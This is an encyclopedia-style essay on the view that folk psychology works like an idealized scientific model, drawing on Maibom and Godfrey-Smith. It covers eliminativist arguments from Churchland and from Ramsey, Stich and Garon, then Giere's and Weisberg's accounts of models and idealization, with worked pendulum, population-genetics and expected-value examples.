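# Folk Psychology as a Family of Idealized Models

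## Folk psychology and the argument for eliminating belief

Folk psychology is the everyday ability to explain and predict what people do by ascribing to them mental states such as beliefs, desires, hopes, fears and intentions. Cognitive scientists often call it naive psychology or mindreading. Almost every adult has it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997), philosophers think that a range of moral, legal, educational and clinical practices depend on it.

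Suppose that Anna, alone at home, hears a knock. She believes that someone is at the door and wants to know who it is before she opens it. Anyone who knows this much will expect her to look through the peep-hole, and will usually be right, without knowing anything about her brain. If she thinks the noise is the pipes, or doesn't care who is there, the prediction changes. Stich and Ravenscroft (1994) give this example in *What is folk psychology?* and point out that people use the same ability to describe each other's beliefs and desires, to explain and predict actions by them, and often to anticipate an action without putting anything into words. People also assent to general claims, for instance that a person at a bar who wants to order a beer, and has no stronger conflicting desire, will typically order one.

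Philosophers disagree about what our ability to understand people in terms of beliefs and desires consists in. If folk psychology is a theory, it may be false, and beliefs may turn out to be as unreal as witches. Heidi Maibom and Peter Godfrey-Smith, in papers from 2003 onwards, proposed that the ability works more like the idealized models of science. A physicist who uses a model of a frictionless pendulum knows that no such pendulum exists but finds the model useful anyway. Their proposal is interesting largely because of how it affects the argument that beliefs do not exist.

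### Theory or simulation

Most of the states at issue are propositional attitudes. The name is Bertrand Russell's, for mental states whose content one gives with a that-clause: Anna believes that someone is at the door, and she could equally hope it or fear it. Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, compared such phrases with the ones physicists use for quantities. "Has a mass of *n* kilograms" describes a particular body once somebody puts in a number. Because numbers stand in arithmetical relations, physicists can state laws that hold for all of them: a body of mass *m* under a net force *f* accelerates at *f/m*. "Believes that *p*" works in the same way, with propositions in place of numbers and logical relations in place of arithmetical ones. Two of the laws that Churchland drew out of common sense are, in words:

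- If a person believes that *p*, and believes that if *p* then *q*, then, barring confusion, distraction and so on, the person believes that *q*.
- If a person desires that *p*, believes that if *q* then *p*, and is able to bring it about that *q*, then, barring conflicting desires or preferred strategies, the person brings it about that *q*.

If *p* is "Anna knows who is at the door" and *q* is "Anna looks through the peep-hole", the law about desire yields the prediction. Churchland noted that the classical gas law also needs a "barring" clause, for very high pressures and densities, so the "barring" clauses in folk psychology need not be cheating.

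Theory-theory is the view that people predict Anna's behaviour by using a body of knowledge about how minds work, much as an engineer uses mechanics. Its ancestor is a fable that Wilfrid Sellars published in 1956, in which a genius named Jones lives among people who can speak only of publicly observable things. Jones explains their intelligent behaviour by supposing that something like silent speech goes on inside them. David Lewis made the view more exact in the early 1970s. He treated the platitudes about mental states that nearly everyone accepts as one theory, and defined mental states "as the occupants of the causal roles specified by the theory" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory of Mind*). A belief is then, roughly, whatever perception produces in a person that joins with desires to produce action. Jerry Fodor held that real inner states fill these roles,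 and that each has a content and causes what people do. Nobody teaches children such a theory, and as Adam Morton observes in *Folk Psychology*, nobody can write it out in enough detail to settle, say, when a stronger motive will overrule a weaker one. Theory-theorists therefore usually suppose that people know it tacitly, as Noam Chomsky thinks they know the grammar of their language.

Simulation theory removes the need for most of that knowledge. Its defenders hold that people interpret others by applying their own reasoning to the other person's presumed situation. To predict someone's answer to 120 × 13, for example, they work it out themselves and suppose that the other person will also get 1,560. Morton takes this sort of case from the philosopher Jane Heal. His other case fits Robert Gordon's version of the theory. A driver sees a deer run in front of the car ahead, decides what she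 would do in that car, and, without swerving herself, expects its driver to brake hard and swerve. She needs some information about him, such as whether he hates deer more than he loves his car, but she needs no laws about how beliefs and desires combine.

### The argument in four steps

Eliminativism is the view that beliefs and the other propositional attitudes do not exist, because the theory that posits them is false. The argument for it goes like this:

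1. Folk psychology is a theory, and "belief" and "desire" are terms of that theory.
2. The terms of a theory refer to something only if the theory is largely true.
3. Folk psychology is largely false.
4. So "belief" and "desire" refer to nothing. There are no beliefs and no desires.

Eliminativists compare beliefs and desires to phlogiston, the substance that chemists before Lavoisier thought burning bodies gave off. When Lavoisier's chemistry replaced theirs, people concluded that phlogiston did not exist, not that it was oxygen and earlier chemists had got some of its properties wrong. Historians ask whether Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation because he wanted to abolish slavery or because he thought it would weaken the Confederacy. If eliminativism is right, both explanations are false, since nobody has ever wanted or thought anything. Fodor said that the collapse of folk psychology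 might be "the greatest intellectual catastrophe in the history of our species".

Stich and Ravenscroft complain that eliminativists rarely argue explicitly for the last step, from the claim that folk psychology is badly wrong to the conclusion that beliefs don't exist. The step follows if a theory's terms refer only when the theory is largely true. Lewis's definition gives this claim some support, because if "belief" means whatever plays a certain role, and nothing plays anything like that role, the word refers to nothing. The claim is still open to doubt, since Ptolemy was badly wrong about the planets and the planets exist.

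### Churchland's case that the theory is false

Churchland thought folk psychology was so obviously a theory that he called it a mystery why philosophers had taken so long to notice. He focused on arguing, on three grounds, that it is probably a bad theory.

One of Paul Churchland's arguments against folk psychology is that it leaves too much unexplained. His examples were mental illness, creative imagination, differences in intelligence, sleep, how we catch a fly ball on the run, how we construct a three-dimensional visual image from two flat ones, and how memory finds what is relevant so quickly. Learning troubled him most. If learning consists of storing and manipulating propositional attitudes, such as beliefs, nobody can explain in those terms how infants learn to have and manipulate propositional attitudes in the first place.

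He also appealed to history. People once explained the wind by its anger and the sea by its fury, but over the last two or three thousand years they have limited such explanations to human beings and the higher animals. Even there, he thought, we explain behaviour hardly better than Sophocles did. He therefore considered folk psychology what the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos called a degenerating research programme.

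Churchland thought the worst failing of folk psychology was its isolation from the sciences. He argued that physics, chemistry, evolutionary theory, physiology and neuroscience fit together into one growing account of human beings, and that beliefs and desires have no place in it. He compared their position to that of the alchemists' four spirits when modern chemistry was taking shape.

These charges are not equally strong. Folk psychology's failure to explain sleep or how people catch fly balls counts against it only if it is a theory of everything the mind does. People ascribe beliefs mainly to make sense of what others do on purpose, and Churchland called their success at that remarkable, though he suspected that selective application and forced interpretation explained much of it. The charge of stagnation rests on an impression about Sophocles, not on any measure of how well people predict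 behavior. Poor fit with neuroscience would be the most serious problem, but in 1981 it was largely a forecast, and Churchland conceded that a successful reduction could not be ruled out. He concluded that folk psychology is "a serious candidate for outright elimination" and said that the facts supported nothing stronger.

Functionalists define mental states by their causal roles rather than by what they are made of, and some of them inferred that no discovery about the brain could displace belief. Churchland replied that a clever alchemist could have defended alchemy the same way, by redefining "ensouled by mercury" as a functional state, such as the disposition to shine and to melt under heat. Since the same defence would have protected alchemy, it is no evidence for folk psychology. Others objected that eliminativism refutes itself, because nobody can assert it meaningfully without believing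 it. Churchland answered with an imaginary seventeenth-century vitalist, who argues that anyone denying the existence of vital spirit must lack it, must therefore be dead, and so can't be saying anything. Like the vitalist, those who say eliminativism refutes itself assume the theory in dispute.

### The argument from networks

Churchland had to appeal to a neuroscience that did not yet exist, but Ramsey, Stich and Garon could build the kind of model they discussed in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990). A connectionist network consists of simple units that pass numbers to one another along connections of differing strengths, or weights. Ramsey and colleagues argued that if human memory is a network of a certain kind, it contains nothing that could be a belief.

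They start from a set of assumptions they call propositional modularity. When people explain one another, they treat beliefs as separate states that have meanings and cause things. For example, Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Inspector Clouseau believes that the village hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train is out of service. When the butler says that he spent the night at the hotel and came back on the train, Clouseau infers that he is lying. He might have relied on his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both, and people assume there is a fact about which he used.

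Their Network A had sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They coded sixteen sentences, ten true ("Dogs have fur") and six false ("Fish have legs"), as strings of sixteen digits. Back-propagation, a standard learning procedure, then adjusted the weights until the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The trained network also responded correctly to "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which were not in the training set. So in some sense it stores the information that dogs have fur, but no part of it stores only that. Each answer depends on many weights, which also affect other answers, so it is unclear what it would mean to ask whether the information about the train was at work in such a system rather than the information about the hotel.

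They trained Network B on the same sixteen sentences plus "Fish have eggs". In most of the memory systems that psychologists had proposed before then, adding a fact would add an item that a researcher could identify. Networks A and B instead had many widespread differences, and no single difference represented the added fact. Countless other networks could also store "Dogs have fur", and they need not share any feature that can be described in terms of units and weights. In common-sense psychology, by contrast, people who believe that dogs have fur form a psychological kind.

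Ramsey and colleagues argue that the belief can't be the pattern of activity in the four hidden units when the sentence comes in, because beliefs last. Most readers have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, even while thinking of other things, whereas the pattern disappears as soon as the input changes. A standing disposition to produce the pattern does last, but the dispositions in such a network can't be separated, so one can't be inactive while another is active.

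The argument has two weaknesses, and they acknowledge both. First, they can't rule out that the network stores its sentences separately in some hidden way, and they grant that finding such a way would seriously undermine their case. Second, they claim only that if human memory works like this, there are no beliefs. They offer no evidence that it does, and a reader who is surer of beliefs than of connectionism can instead conclude that human memory doesn't work like these networks. Like Churchland's argument, theirs depends on future evidence to show that folk psychology is largely false, but it is far more definite.

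### Where the theory is

Ramsey and colleagues assumed that folk psychology is a theory and left others to defend that claim. Four years later one of them, Stephen Stich, asked with Ian Ravenscroft what this theory is and where one would find it. They concluded that philosophers had been using "folk psychology" to refer to quite different things.

On what they call an external account, folk psychology is the collection of platitudes about minds that people accept, or a tidy set of principles that entails those platitudes. A linguist can similarly write a grammar that captures speakers' judgements about sentences without claiming anything about what goes on in their heads. Folk psychology on this account consists of statements that can be false, so the eliminativist has a target. But it may be a poor one, because several different sets of principles might capture the platitudes equally well,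 which leaves no single theory to refute, and none of them need have anything to do with how people actually work out what Anna will do.

An internal account identifies folk psychology with whatever is in people's heads that enables them to predict and explain one another's behaviour. Stich and Ravenscroft illustrate the possibilities with Fodor's joke about a little man in the head who looks things up in a library. If his book on minds contains statements ("people who want *p* generally..."), the eliminativist can ask whether they are true. If it contains only instructions, like a recipe, it can be good or bad but not false, although the instructions may presuppose something false. The same is true if the information is stored in a connectionist network, or in some other non-linguistic form that nobody could translate into sentences in one well-motivated way. If the eliminativist relies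 on an internal theory, the argument therefore depends on what psychology discovers about how this information is stored. Evidence that a network stores what Anna believes would help the case against belief, but evidence that her neighbour uses a network to predict her would weaken it.

Simulation theory looks even worse for eliminativism, but it would rule out only the internal reading of folk psychology. People who simulate still accept platitudes about belief and desire, and someone could systematize those platitudes into a theory that turned out to be badly wrong. Stich had argued with Shaun Nichols in 1992 that if people predict one another without a theory, there is no theory to be false, but by 1994 Ravenscroft had persuaded him otherwise.

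Maibom and Godfrey-Smith attack the first step, that folk psychology is a theory with "belief" and "desire" among its terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy nevertheless classifies their view as a variety of theory-theory, reasonably enough, since they too think people apply general knowledge of minds to Anna. But they deny that this knowledge is a fixed set of laws like Churchland's, and without such laws it is much less clear what the eliminativist is calling false.

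## What makes a model different from a theory

Maibom and Godfrey-Smith took their idea of a model largely from the philosopher of science Ronald Giere. Philosophers had usually treated a scientific theory as a set of statements about the world, each of them true or false. In *How Models Are Used to Represent Reality*, Giere (2004) thought this left out both the models that scientists build and the scientists who use them. He summed up scientific representation in the formula "S uses X to represent W for purposes P", where S is one or more scientists, W is part of the world, and X is usually a model.

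On Giere's account, a scientist who applies a model first writes a description, usually some equations and a list of simplifying assumptions, that specifies an imaginary system, the model. She then picks out a real system, the target, and claims that it resembles the model in certain respects and to a certain degree. The description is true of the model more or less automatically because it defines the model, but this claim, called a theoretical hypothesis, is about the world and can be wrong.

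In physics, the description of a model usually starts from general principles. Newton's second law relates force, mass and acceleration, but it doesn't specify which forces act on anything in particular, so Giere thinks that nobody can test it on its own. He treats it as a template for making models. If a physicist adds the condition that the force pulls an object back towards its resting point in proportion to its distance from that point, she has a model, the simple harmonic oscillator. She can apply it to a weight on a spring, a two-atom molecule, the free end of a beam, or a pendulum with a small swing. But even "a weight on a spring" describes an abstract object. She has to apply the model to a particular weight on a particular spring before she makes a claim that measurement could refute.

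### Which sentence about the pendulum is false

An ideal pendulum is a point mass on a string that has no mass and doesn't stretch, swinging with no friction and no air. If the string has length *L*, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and θ is the angle from the vertical, Newton's law gives the angular acceleration as −(*g*/*L*) sin θ. Nobody can write down a simple exact formula for the period of this motion. But when θ is small and measured in radians, sin θ is almost equal to θ. A physicist who replaces one by the other gets the harmonic oscillator, with the period

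*T* = 2π√(*L*/*g*)

A pendulum one metre long has a period of about 2.01 seconds, taking *g* as 9.81 metres per second squared. The formula has no term for how far the pendulum swings.

Suppose someone pulls a real one-metre pendulum back to 30 degrees and lets go. At that angle θ is 0.524 and sin θ is 0.500, so the small-angle model makes the pull towards the centre about 5 per cent too strong, and its pendulum swings too fast. If the physicist keeps the sine, she multiplies the small-angle period by a correction that begins 1 + θ₀²/16, where θ₀ is the angle of release, and gets about 2.04 seconds. This figure also comes from a model, which leaves out the air and the size of the weight, but for a small heavy weight on a thin string those errors are much smaller than the 0.03-second difference between the two models. A clock whose pendulum kept swinging that widely would lose about a minute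 an hour if its maker had relied on the small-angle formula.

Consider three sentences that somebody might assert:

- The small-angle model pendulum with a length of one metre has a period of 2.01 seconds.
- The real pendulum, released from 30 degrees, matches the model's period to within a hundredth of a second.
- The real pendulum, released from 30 degrees, matches the model's period to within 2 per cent.

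The sentence about the model pendulum is true, and only a mistake in the mathematics could show otherwise. The hypothesis of a match to within a hundredth of a second is false, but the hypothesis of a match to within 2 per cent is true, because the gap is about 1.7 per cent. Someone who finds out that the stricter hypothesis is false can claim a looser fit, put the sine back, or use the small-angle model only for small swings. For a swing of 5 degrees the gap is about a thousandth of a second, so the stricter hypothesis would be true. She has no reason to conclude that the small-angle model is a false description of something, and certainly not that there are no pendulums.

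Textbooks often state the formula as a law about pendulums in general, but as a universal claim about real pendulums it is false. One remedy is to add a clause that excludes wide swings, friction and so on. Churchland added a similar clause to his laws of belief and desire. Giere doesn't think this works. Nobody can complete a list of exceptions, and leaving the clause open makes the law nearly trivial. He would keep the simple law, treat it as true of the model, and put the qualifications into the claims about where and how accurately the model applies. Churchland's laws could be treated the same way. They would then be true of an imaginary reasoner who is never confused or distracted, and it would be a separate question how closely Anna resembles that reasoner when she hears the knock at her door.

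Giere admits that we don't have to talk this way. We could say that the physicist was testing whether a statement about the pendulum's period was true, or nearly true, and Giere has no argument to rule that out. A philosopher who prefers the older picture could also define a theory as the model together with every hypothesis about it, so that the theory would be false if any one hypothesis were. But that philosopher would still need to know which hypothesis had failed, and a physicist who learned about the 30-degree swing would still use the formula for small swings.

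### Leaving out and distorting

A description of an ideal pendulum leaves out details such as the colour of the weight, and it includes a string without mass, which no real pendulum has. Godfrey-Smith (2006), in *Abstractions, Idealizations, and Evolutionary Biology*, distinguishes abstraction, which leaves things out, from idealization, which treats things as having features they clearly lack. An abstract description can be literally true, and every description is abstract to some degree, since nobody can mention everything. Idealization is optional, though a scientist who tried to avoid it altogether would have to give up a great deal of science.

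The two are easy to confuse because people describe both as leaving something out. A physicist who writes a pendulum's equation of motion without a friction term has described an imaginary pendulum with no friction, even if she thinks she has only left friction unmentioned. Godfrey-Smith thinks mathematics often forces people to do this, because it is hard to write an equation that omits a cause of the motion it describes without treating that cause as absent.

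The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science*, following the philosopher John Norton, distinguishes approximation from idealization. Saying that the pendulum on the wall has a period of roughly two seconds is an approximation, because it describes the real pendulum inexactly. If we reason about the pendulum as if its weight were a point, we are idealizing, because we are using an imaginary pendulum to stand for the real one.

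Godfrey-Smith points out that a very unrealistic idealization can be the right one for a given purpose, and that one much closer to the truth can be a bad one. When people pretend that some features of a system don't exist and their simple description works well, they can make the mistake of concluding that those features really don't exist.

### Three reasons to distort

In *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007), Michael Weisberg defined idealization as intentionally introducing distortion into scientific theories. In *Idealization* (2014), Elliott-Graves and Weisberg argued that it consists of three practices, each with its own justification.

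*Galilean idealization* introduces a known distortion to make a problem tractable. The scientist expects that someone could remove the distortion when better methods come along. Galileo worked this way, and so does a physicist who treats an ice rink as frictionless or replaces sin θ with θ. Ernan McMullin, who described this practice in 1985, thought that many idealizations are harmless because scientists can, at least in principle, replace them. The pendulum supports his view, since putting the sine back changes the calculated period from 2.01 to 2.04 seconds, which is closer to what a stopwatch would show.

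Robert Batterman and Collin Rice have argued that some distortions can't be removed without dismantling the whole model. In *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, Luo and Chua (2026) respond to a related worry, that scientists may not be justified in relying on an idealization unless they can undo it. They argue that philosophers' standard account of de-idealization is itself too idealized. Drawing on examples from physics, they count a wider range of procedures as de-idealization, including some that don't bring a model as close to a realistic one as the standard account requires.

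*Minimalist idealization* isolates the few causes that matter most. George Akerlof's 1970 model of the car market, for example, explains why used cars sell for so much less than new ones solely by the fact that sellers know more about their cars than buyers do. Buyers can't tell a good used car from a bad one, so they will pay only what an average one is worth. Owners of good cars then keep them, the average gets worse, and the price drops further. Real prices also depend on fashion, fuel costs and much else. An economist who uses the model to explain the price gap would leave these factors out even if she had the computing power to include them, because she thinks they would only obscure the explanation.

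Distorting factors in a model is justified only if those factors don't matter much. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* describes a similar defence of models of natural selection that ignore chance and migration. A biologist was right to ignore these factors if putting them back hardly changes the predictions, but a large change means she left out one of the main causes. Some philosophers doubt that models as extreme as Akerlof's are informative representations of anything real.

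*Multiple-models idealization* uses several incompatible models of one thing. Giere's example is water. A scientist who studies diffusion or Brownian motion (the jittering of pollen grains in water) models water as a collection of molecules, while an engineer who studies water in pipes models it as a continuous fluid. Water can't be both, but the scientist and the engineer don't contradict each other, because each uses a model for a particular purpose and neither claims that water resembles the model in every respect. The biologist Richard Levins argued in 1966 that modellers can't avoid trade-offs, because no single model can have every virtue to the highest degree. For instance, a modeller may have to give up some realism to cover more cases.

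The two models of water differ in what they can explain, however. Giere notes that a physicist can explain in principle why a continuous-fluid model fits a large body of molecules so well, though nobody knows how to build a molecular model of water flowing through a pipe, but nobody can explain Brownian motion with a continuous fluid. He thinks this asymmetry is the closest we can get to saying what water "really" is, though engineers still use the fluid model.

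Walmsley (2018), in *Everything Wrong with Multi-Model Idealization*, argues that the minimalist kind in Weisberg's classification is too minimal, and that the multiple-models kind gives a wrong account of ensemble modelling, an important practice in which scientists use a set of models together. These objections are to how Weisberg describes the kinds. Scientists still have different reasons for distorting, and they plan to remove the distortion only in the Galilean case.

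### Families of models

So far "the model" has meant a single imaginary system, but scientists who talk about "the" model of something usually mean a whole class of them. Godfrey-Smith (2005), in *Folk Psychology as a Model*, illustrates this with the one-locus model of natural selection. A locus is a position on a chromosome. Suppose that the gene at some locus comes in two variants, A and S. People carry two copies of the gene, so there are three combinations, or genotypes: AA, AS and SS. The modeller assigns each genotype a fitness, written *w*, which measures how well its bearers survive and reproduce. Let *p* be the share of A among all copies of the gene in the population and *q* the share of S. If people mate at random, the share of S in the next generation is

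*q*′ = *q*(*p·w*(AS) + *q·w*(SS)) / (*p*²·*w*(AA) + 2*pq·w*(AS) + *q*²·*w*(SS))

The expression in brackets on the top line is the average fitness of the bearers of S, and the bottom line is the average fitness of the whole population. If the bearers of S do better than average, S spreads.

Here are two members of the family, with invented numbers. In the first, the fitnesses of AA, AS and SS are 0.9, 1 and 0.2. This roughly describes the sickle-cell gene where malaria is common, since one copy protects against malaria and two copies cause a serious disease. If S starts at 1 per cent, it rises to 1.1 per cent in the next generation and eventually settles at one ninth, or about 11 per cent. In the second, there is no malaria, so AA and AS both have a fitness of 1 and SS still has 0.2. S then falls from 1 per cent to 0.99 per cent in one generation and keeps falling towards zero. Both models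 have the same ingredients, combined in the same way, but the first imaginary population keeps a harmful gene indefinitely and the second slowly loses it.

A biologist who has mastered the one-locus model can build a case with any fitnesses that interest her, work out how it will behave and compare it with others. She also has a general sense of what depends on what. Godfrey-Smith observes that people use the word "model" for one imaginary population, for the whole class of them, and for the toolkit of concepts they use to describe the class. Some modelers begin with an equation like the one above and fill in values, while others begin with ingredients, see how they interact, and may never arrive at a general equation.

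Even the simplest models in the family both leave some things out (abstraction) and distort others (idealization). For Godfrey-Smith, describing a population only by its gene frequencies at one locus is abstraction. Assuming an infinite population, which biologists do to remove the effects of chance, is idealization. Assuming no mutation is almost certainly idealization too, and so is treating fitnesses as constant, because real environments change. Random mating could be true of some population, but it is probably also an idealization.

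So no real population belongs to the family, but biologists use it to understand many real ones. Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Models and Fictions in Science*, compares such a model to the hub of a wheel. Biologists know exactly how the imaginary case behaves, and they use it to understand each real population by adding whatever ecological and demographic details they need. He thinks this is why idealized models often stay in use after a science has matured.

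### All theories or one kind of work

Philosophers had been talking about families of models since the 1960s, but many of them used "model" in a different sense. In logic, a model of a set of sentences is a structure that makes all of them true. Patrick Suppes, and later Frederick Suppe and Bas van Fraassen, used this notion or something close to it to say what scientific theories are. Earlier philosophers had thought of a theory as a set of sentences in a formal language. The newer position, which came to be called the semantic view of theories, holds that a theory is a family of models and that the sentences are just one way of describing them.

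On most versions of the semantic view, models must stand in a strict relation to the world, usually isomorphism. Two structures are isomorphic if their members can be paired so that every relation among the members of one matches a relation among the members of the other. For example, three stacked books are isomorphic to the numbers 1, 2 and 3. If the bottom book is paired with 1, the middle with 2 and the top with 3, one book is higher than another exactly when its number is greater. This standard is precise, but idealized models rarely meet it. An ideal pendulum swings forever while a real one comes to rest, so their motions don't fully correspond. Some defenders of the semantic view therefore require only partial isomorphism.

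Giere requires only similarity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, similarity handles inexact and simplified models better, but the notion is empty until someone specifies the relevant respects and degrees, as Giere acknowledged. The theoretical hypothesis specifies them. In the pendulum example, the respect was the period and the degree was a hundredth of a second or 2 per cent.

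Critics have objected to the appeal to similarity. Toon's *Similarity and Scientific Representation* (2012) argues that representation, unlike similarity, doesn't run both ways. Crick and Watson's metal model represents the DNA molecule, but the molecule doesn't represent the model. The original model also closely resembles the copy in London's Science Museum without representing it. And anything is similar to anything else in some respect. Giere replies that models don't represent anything by themselves. Scientists use them to represent things by choosing a target and picking out the similarities they have in mind. Toon agrees that the account must include users, but argues that Giere's version fails to capture what scientists do when they use a model to represent the world. He also asks how similarity could explain nineteenth-century physicists' mechanical models of the ether, which doesn't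 exist and so can't be similar to anything. Nguyen and Frigg's *Scientific Representation* also finds the resemblance view inadequate and proposes a different account.

Godfrey-Smith is untroubled by the charge that similarity is too loose. He points out that when George Orwell published *Animal Farm*, readers saw at once that it was like Soviet Russia, and nobody objected that everything is like everything else or that farm animals did not rule Russia. The example shows that people can judge relevant similarity reliably, which is enough for using models. It doesn't explain what makes a model a model *of* something, and the critics have the stronger argument on that question. But one can separate a description from the claim that a target resembles it without settling that question.

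Godfrey-Smith objects to the scope of the semantic view. Its defenders offer it as an account of all scientific theories, as Giere did with his own version. Godfrey-Smith says in *Reduction in Real Life* that Giere was almost certainly over-reaching, but had given a good sketch of one important kind of scientific work. Weisberg also distinguishes modelling from other ways of building theories. A modeller investigates the world indirectly, by describing a simple imaginary system, working out how it behaves, and then asking how closely something real resembles it. Godfrey-Smith thinks scientists tend to do this when the real system is complicated and they don't know much about its parts. A loose link between model and target is an advantage then, because two scientists can share a model while disagreeing about how it represents its target, which he calls its construal.

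His evidence comes from the history of biology. Darwin's *Origin of Species* contains very little idealization and many facts about actual organisms. In the 1930s, R. A. Fisher studied evolution by imagining effectively infinite populations with no geography and variation at a single locus. In 1987 Leo Buss published a book on how biological individuals evolved that was full of empirical detail and had no mathematics. Eight years later John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry covered many of the same topics with idealized models, most of which they presented in words and pictures. Modelling therefore doesn't depend on equations, which matters if ordinary people do something like it when they think about one another. The examples don't refute the semantic view, since a philosopher could still reconstruct Darwin's theory as a family of structures, but they suggest that the reconstruction would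 hide a real difference in how these biologists worked.

The scope of the account matters for the argument about belief. If all theories are families of models, the theory of phlogiston was one too, and calling folk psychology a model does not by itself protect beliefs from being rejected as phlogiston was. The comparison with phlogiston is much less straightforward if modelling is one kind of work among others. The chemists who believed in phlogiston wrongly claimed that wood contained it, rather than describing an imaginary substance and leaving open how closely anything real resembled it.

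## Godfrey-Smith's account of one core model used in many ways

Godfrey-Smith sketched his account in *On Folk Psychology and Mental Representation* (2004) and set it out in full a year later in *Folk Psychology as a Model*. On this account, at least one aspect of everyday folk-psychological skill is something like facility with a model. People can imagine a mind with certain beliefs and wishes, work out what its owner would do, and use the result to understand a real person. They can do this without first deciding how closely the real mind resembles the imaginary one, and Godfrey-Smith thinks they leave this kind of question open whenever they talk about each other's minds.

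Godfrey-Smith doesn't claim that folk psychology is exactly like a model in biology, and he says he is unsure how best to develop many of the details. Some of his points need only a loose analogy. But he takes seriously a stronger possibility, that people have a basic mental ability to understand complicated things by imagining simpler ones. Psychologists such as Philip Johnson-Laird and Dedre Gentner had studied an ability roughly like this. If it exists, scientists may use an elaborate form of it to build models, and everyone may use a simpler form to work out what Anna will do.

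### Filling in a profile

Godfrey-Smith thinks people fill in a general pattern for minds much as a biologist fills in the fitnesses in the one-locus model. People know what sorts of things a normal mind contains and how these typically interact. To understand one person, they combine elements from a standard stock into what he calls a model psychological profile. These elements include propositional attitudes, which are logically related to one another, as well as emotions, sensations and moods.

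Suppose two of Anna's neighbours hear the knock through the wall. One says Anna is expecting a parcel, so she will go straight to the door. The other says strangers make Anna nervous, so she will look through the peep-hole. Each has described a slightly different imaginary Anna and worked out what that Anna would do. If her light then goes off and nobody answers, they have to work backwards, looking for a profile that would lead someone to sit quietly in the dark. Perhaps she owes rent and thinks the landlord is at the door. A profile can contain a single wish or as much detail as a biographer gathers over years.

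The core model has few parts. It distinguishes beliefs from desires or preferences, and it includes sensory input and behavioural output. A person's actions depend in characteristic ways on her perceptions, memories, goals and temptations. Because the model includes temptation, a man who eats the cake he had resolved to leave alone is an ordinary case rather than an exception to a law.

Godfrey-Smith says much less about how the parts combine. He supposes that there are one or a few ways of combining them, but he doesn't specify any. In the one-locus model, once someone has chosen the fitnesses, an equation determines exactly what happens to a population. But two neighbours could agree on every item in Anna's profile and still disagree about what she would do. This vagueness is probably true to life, since few people could state a rule for weighing curiosity against fear, but it makes this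 a looser model than the biologist's.

### Versions

People who use the model can differ in two independent ways. They may use versions with different internal structures, or they may have different construals of the model, taking it to represent its target in different ways.

Godfrey-Smith's main example of how versions of the model differ is degrees of belief. In the simplest version, a person either believes something or doesn't. But people quite often ask "How sure was she?", and so treat belief as a matter of degree. Philosophers and psychologists have developed this idea into Bayesian theories, which represent degrees of belief as probabilities and describe how a rational person would revise and act on them.

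Here is an example with invented numbers. Anna hears a faint noise and is 30 per cent sure that someone is at the door. An interpreter who uses the simplest version will probably say that she doesn't believe anyone is there, and will expect her to stay on the sofa. In the Bayesian version, Anna weighs what she might gain, multiplied by its probability, against what it will cost her. If finding a visitor is worth 5 to her on some scale, and getting up costs 1, the expected value of getting up is

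0.3 × 5 − 1 = 0.5

This is more than zero, so she gets up. If she were only 10 per cent sure, the value would be −0.5 and she would stay where she was. The first interpreter could predict correctly that she gets up by saying that Anna believes there may be someone at the door. But he could say the same if she were 10 per cent sure, and he would then wrongly expect her to get up.

David Lewis also thought that ordinary people treat belief both as all-or-nothing and as a matter of degree. He held that folk psychology is a theory people know tacitly, that it sometimes contains contrary idealizations, and that it supplies the "grains of salt" people should take with them. Godfrey-Smith comments that this is a lot to ask of tacit knowledge that is supposed to resemble knowledge of grammar. On his own account, an interpreter can use one idea of belief in one conversation and the other in the next,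 as scientists do with the two models of water, without needing a single theory that contains both.

### Construals

Philosophers had argued for decades about what folk psychology implies about the machinery in people's heads. Godfrey-Smith arranges their answers on a scale. At the instrumentalist end, the model is only a device for getting from what a person perceives to what she does. At the realist end, it is a detailed map of the processes inside her. Applied to Anna, who believes that someone is at the door, the answers come out roughly like this:

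- Daniel Dennett, in 1978, took folk psychology to make no claims about the character of the causal processes inside people's heads. Ascribing the belief to Anna helps us predict her, and her brain can work in any way at all.
- Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit, in 1990, thought that it makes fairly weak claims about what goes on inside. Something in Anna has to do roughly the job of a belief, but it could be many different things. Jackson told Godfrey-Smith that these claims are in some ways quite strong but also very safe, because people's behaviour provides so much evidence for them.
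- Jerry Fodor, in 1987, thought the claims were rather strong. Anna has an inner state whose content is that someone is at the door, and this state helps to cause her to look.
- Stephen Stich in 1983, and Ramsey, Stich and Garon later, thought the claims were stronger still. Anna's belief is a separate item, which she could lose without losing any other, and there is a fact about whether it was at work when she got up.

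Egan (1995) could be added near the weak end of the scale. In *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, she defended what she called a "minimalist" construal of folk psychology as the right one, arguing that it fits the evidence about how ordinary people understand belief and is compatible with even the most radical developments in cognitive science. Godfrey-Smith says that, roughly speaking, nobody on the scale is right, because each of these philosophers has mistaken one permissible way of using the model for what folk psychology itself implies.

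How someone construes the model doesn't determine which version of it she uses. Two interpreters may agree that Anna is 30 per cent sure while disagreeing about whether anything in her brain corresponds to that number. And two people who both think of beliefs as separate items in the head may disagree about whether those items come in degrees.

### Why the answer is "Nothing"

A theory's commitments are what the world would have to be like for the theory to be true. If folk psychology is a theory, it must have such commitments, and the eliminativist can try to show that the world does not meet them. Godfrey-Smith holds that folk psychology has no such commitments.

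Godfrey-Smith starts from the point that people don't make a claim about the real world just by describing a model. The folk-psychological model has many possible construals, and the model itself doesn't require any of them. So someone can use it without accepting any particular claim about the brain.

Suppose that neuroscientists found that human memory works like the networks of Ramsey, Stich and Garon. People who had construed the model as a description of separately stored beliefs would be wrong, but people who had used it only to predict their neighbours' behaviour would have nothing to retract. Godfrey-Smith also thinks that cognitive scientists can keep using some parts of the model and dropping others, whatever they discover. He says in the article's abstract that his analysis can "dissolve" the eliminativism debate of the 1980s.

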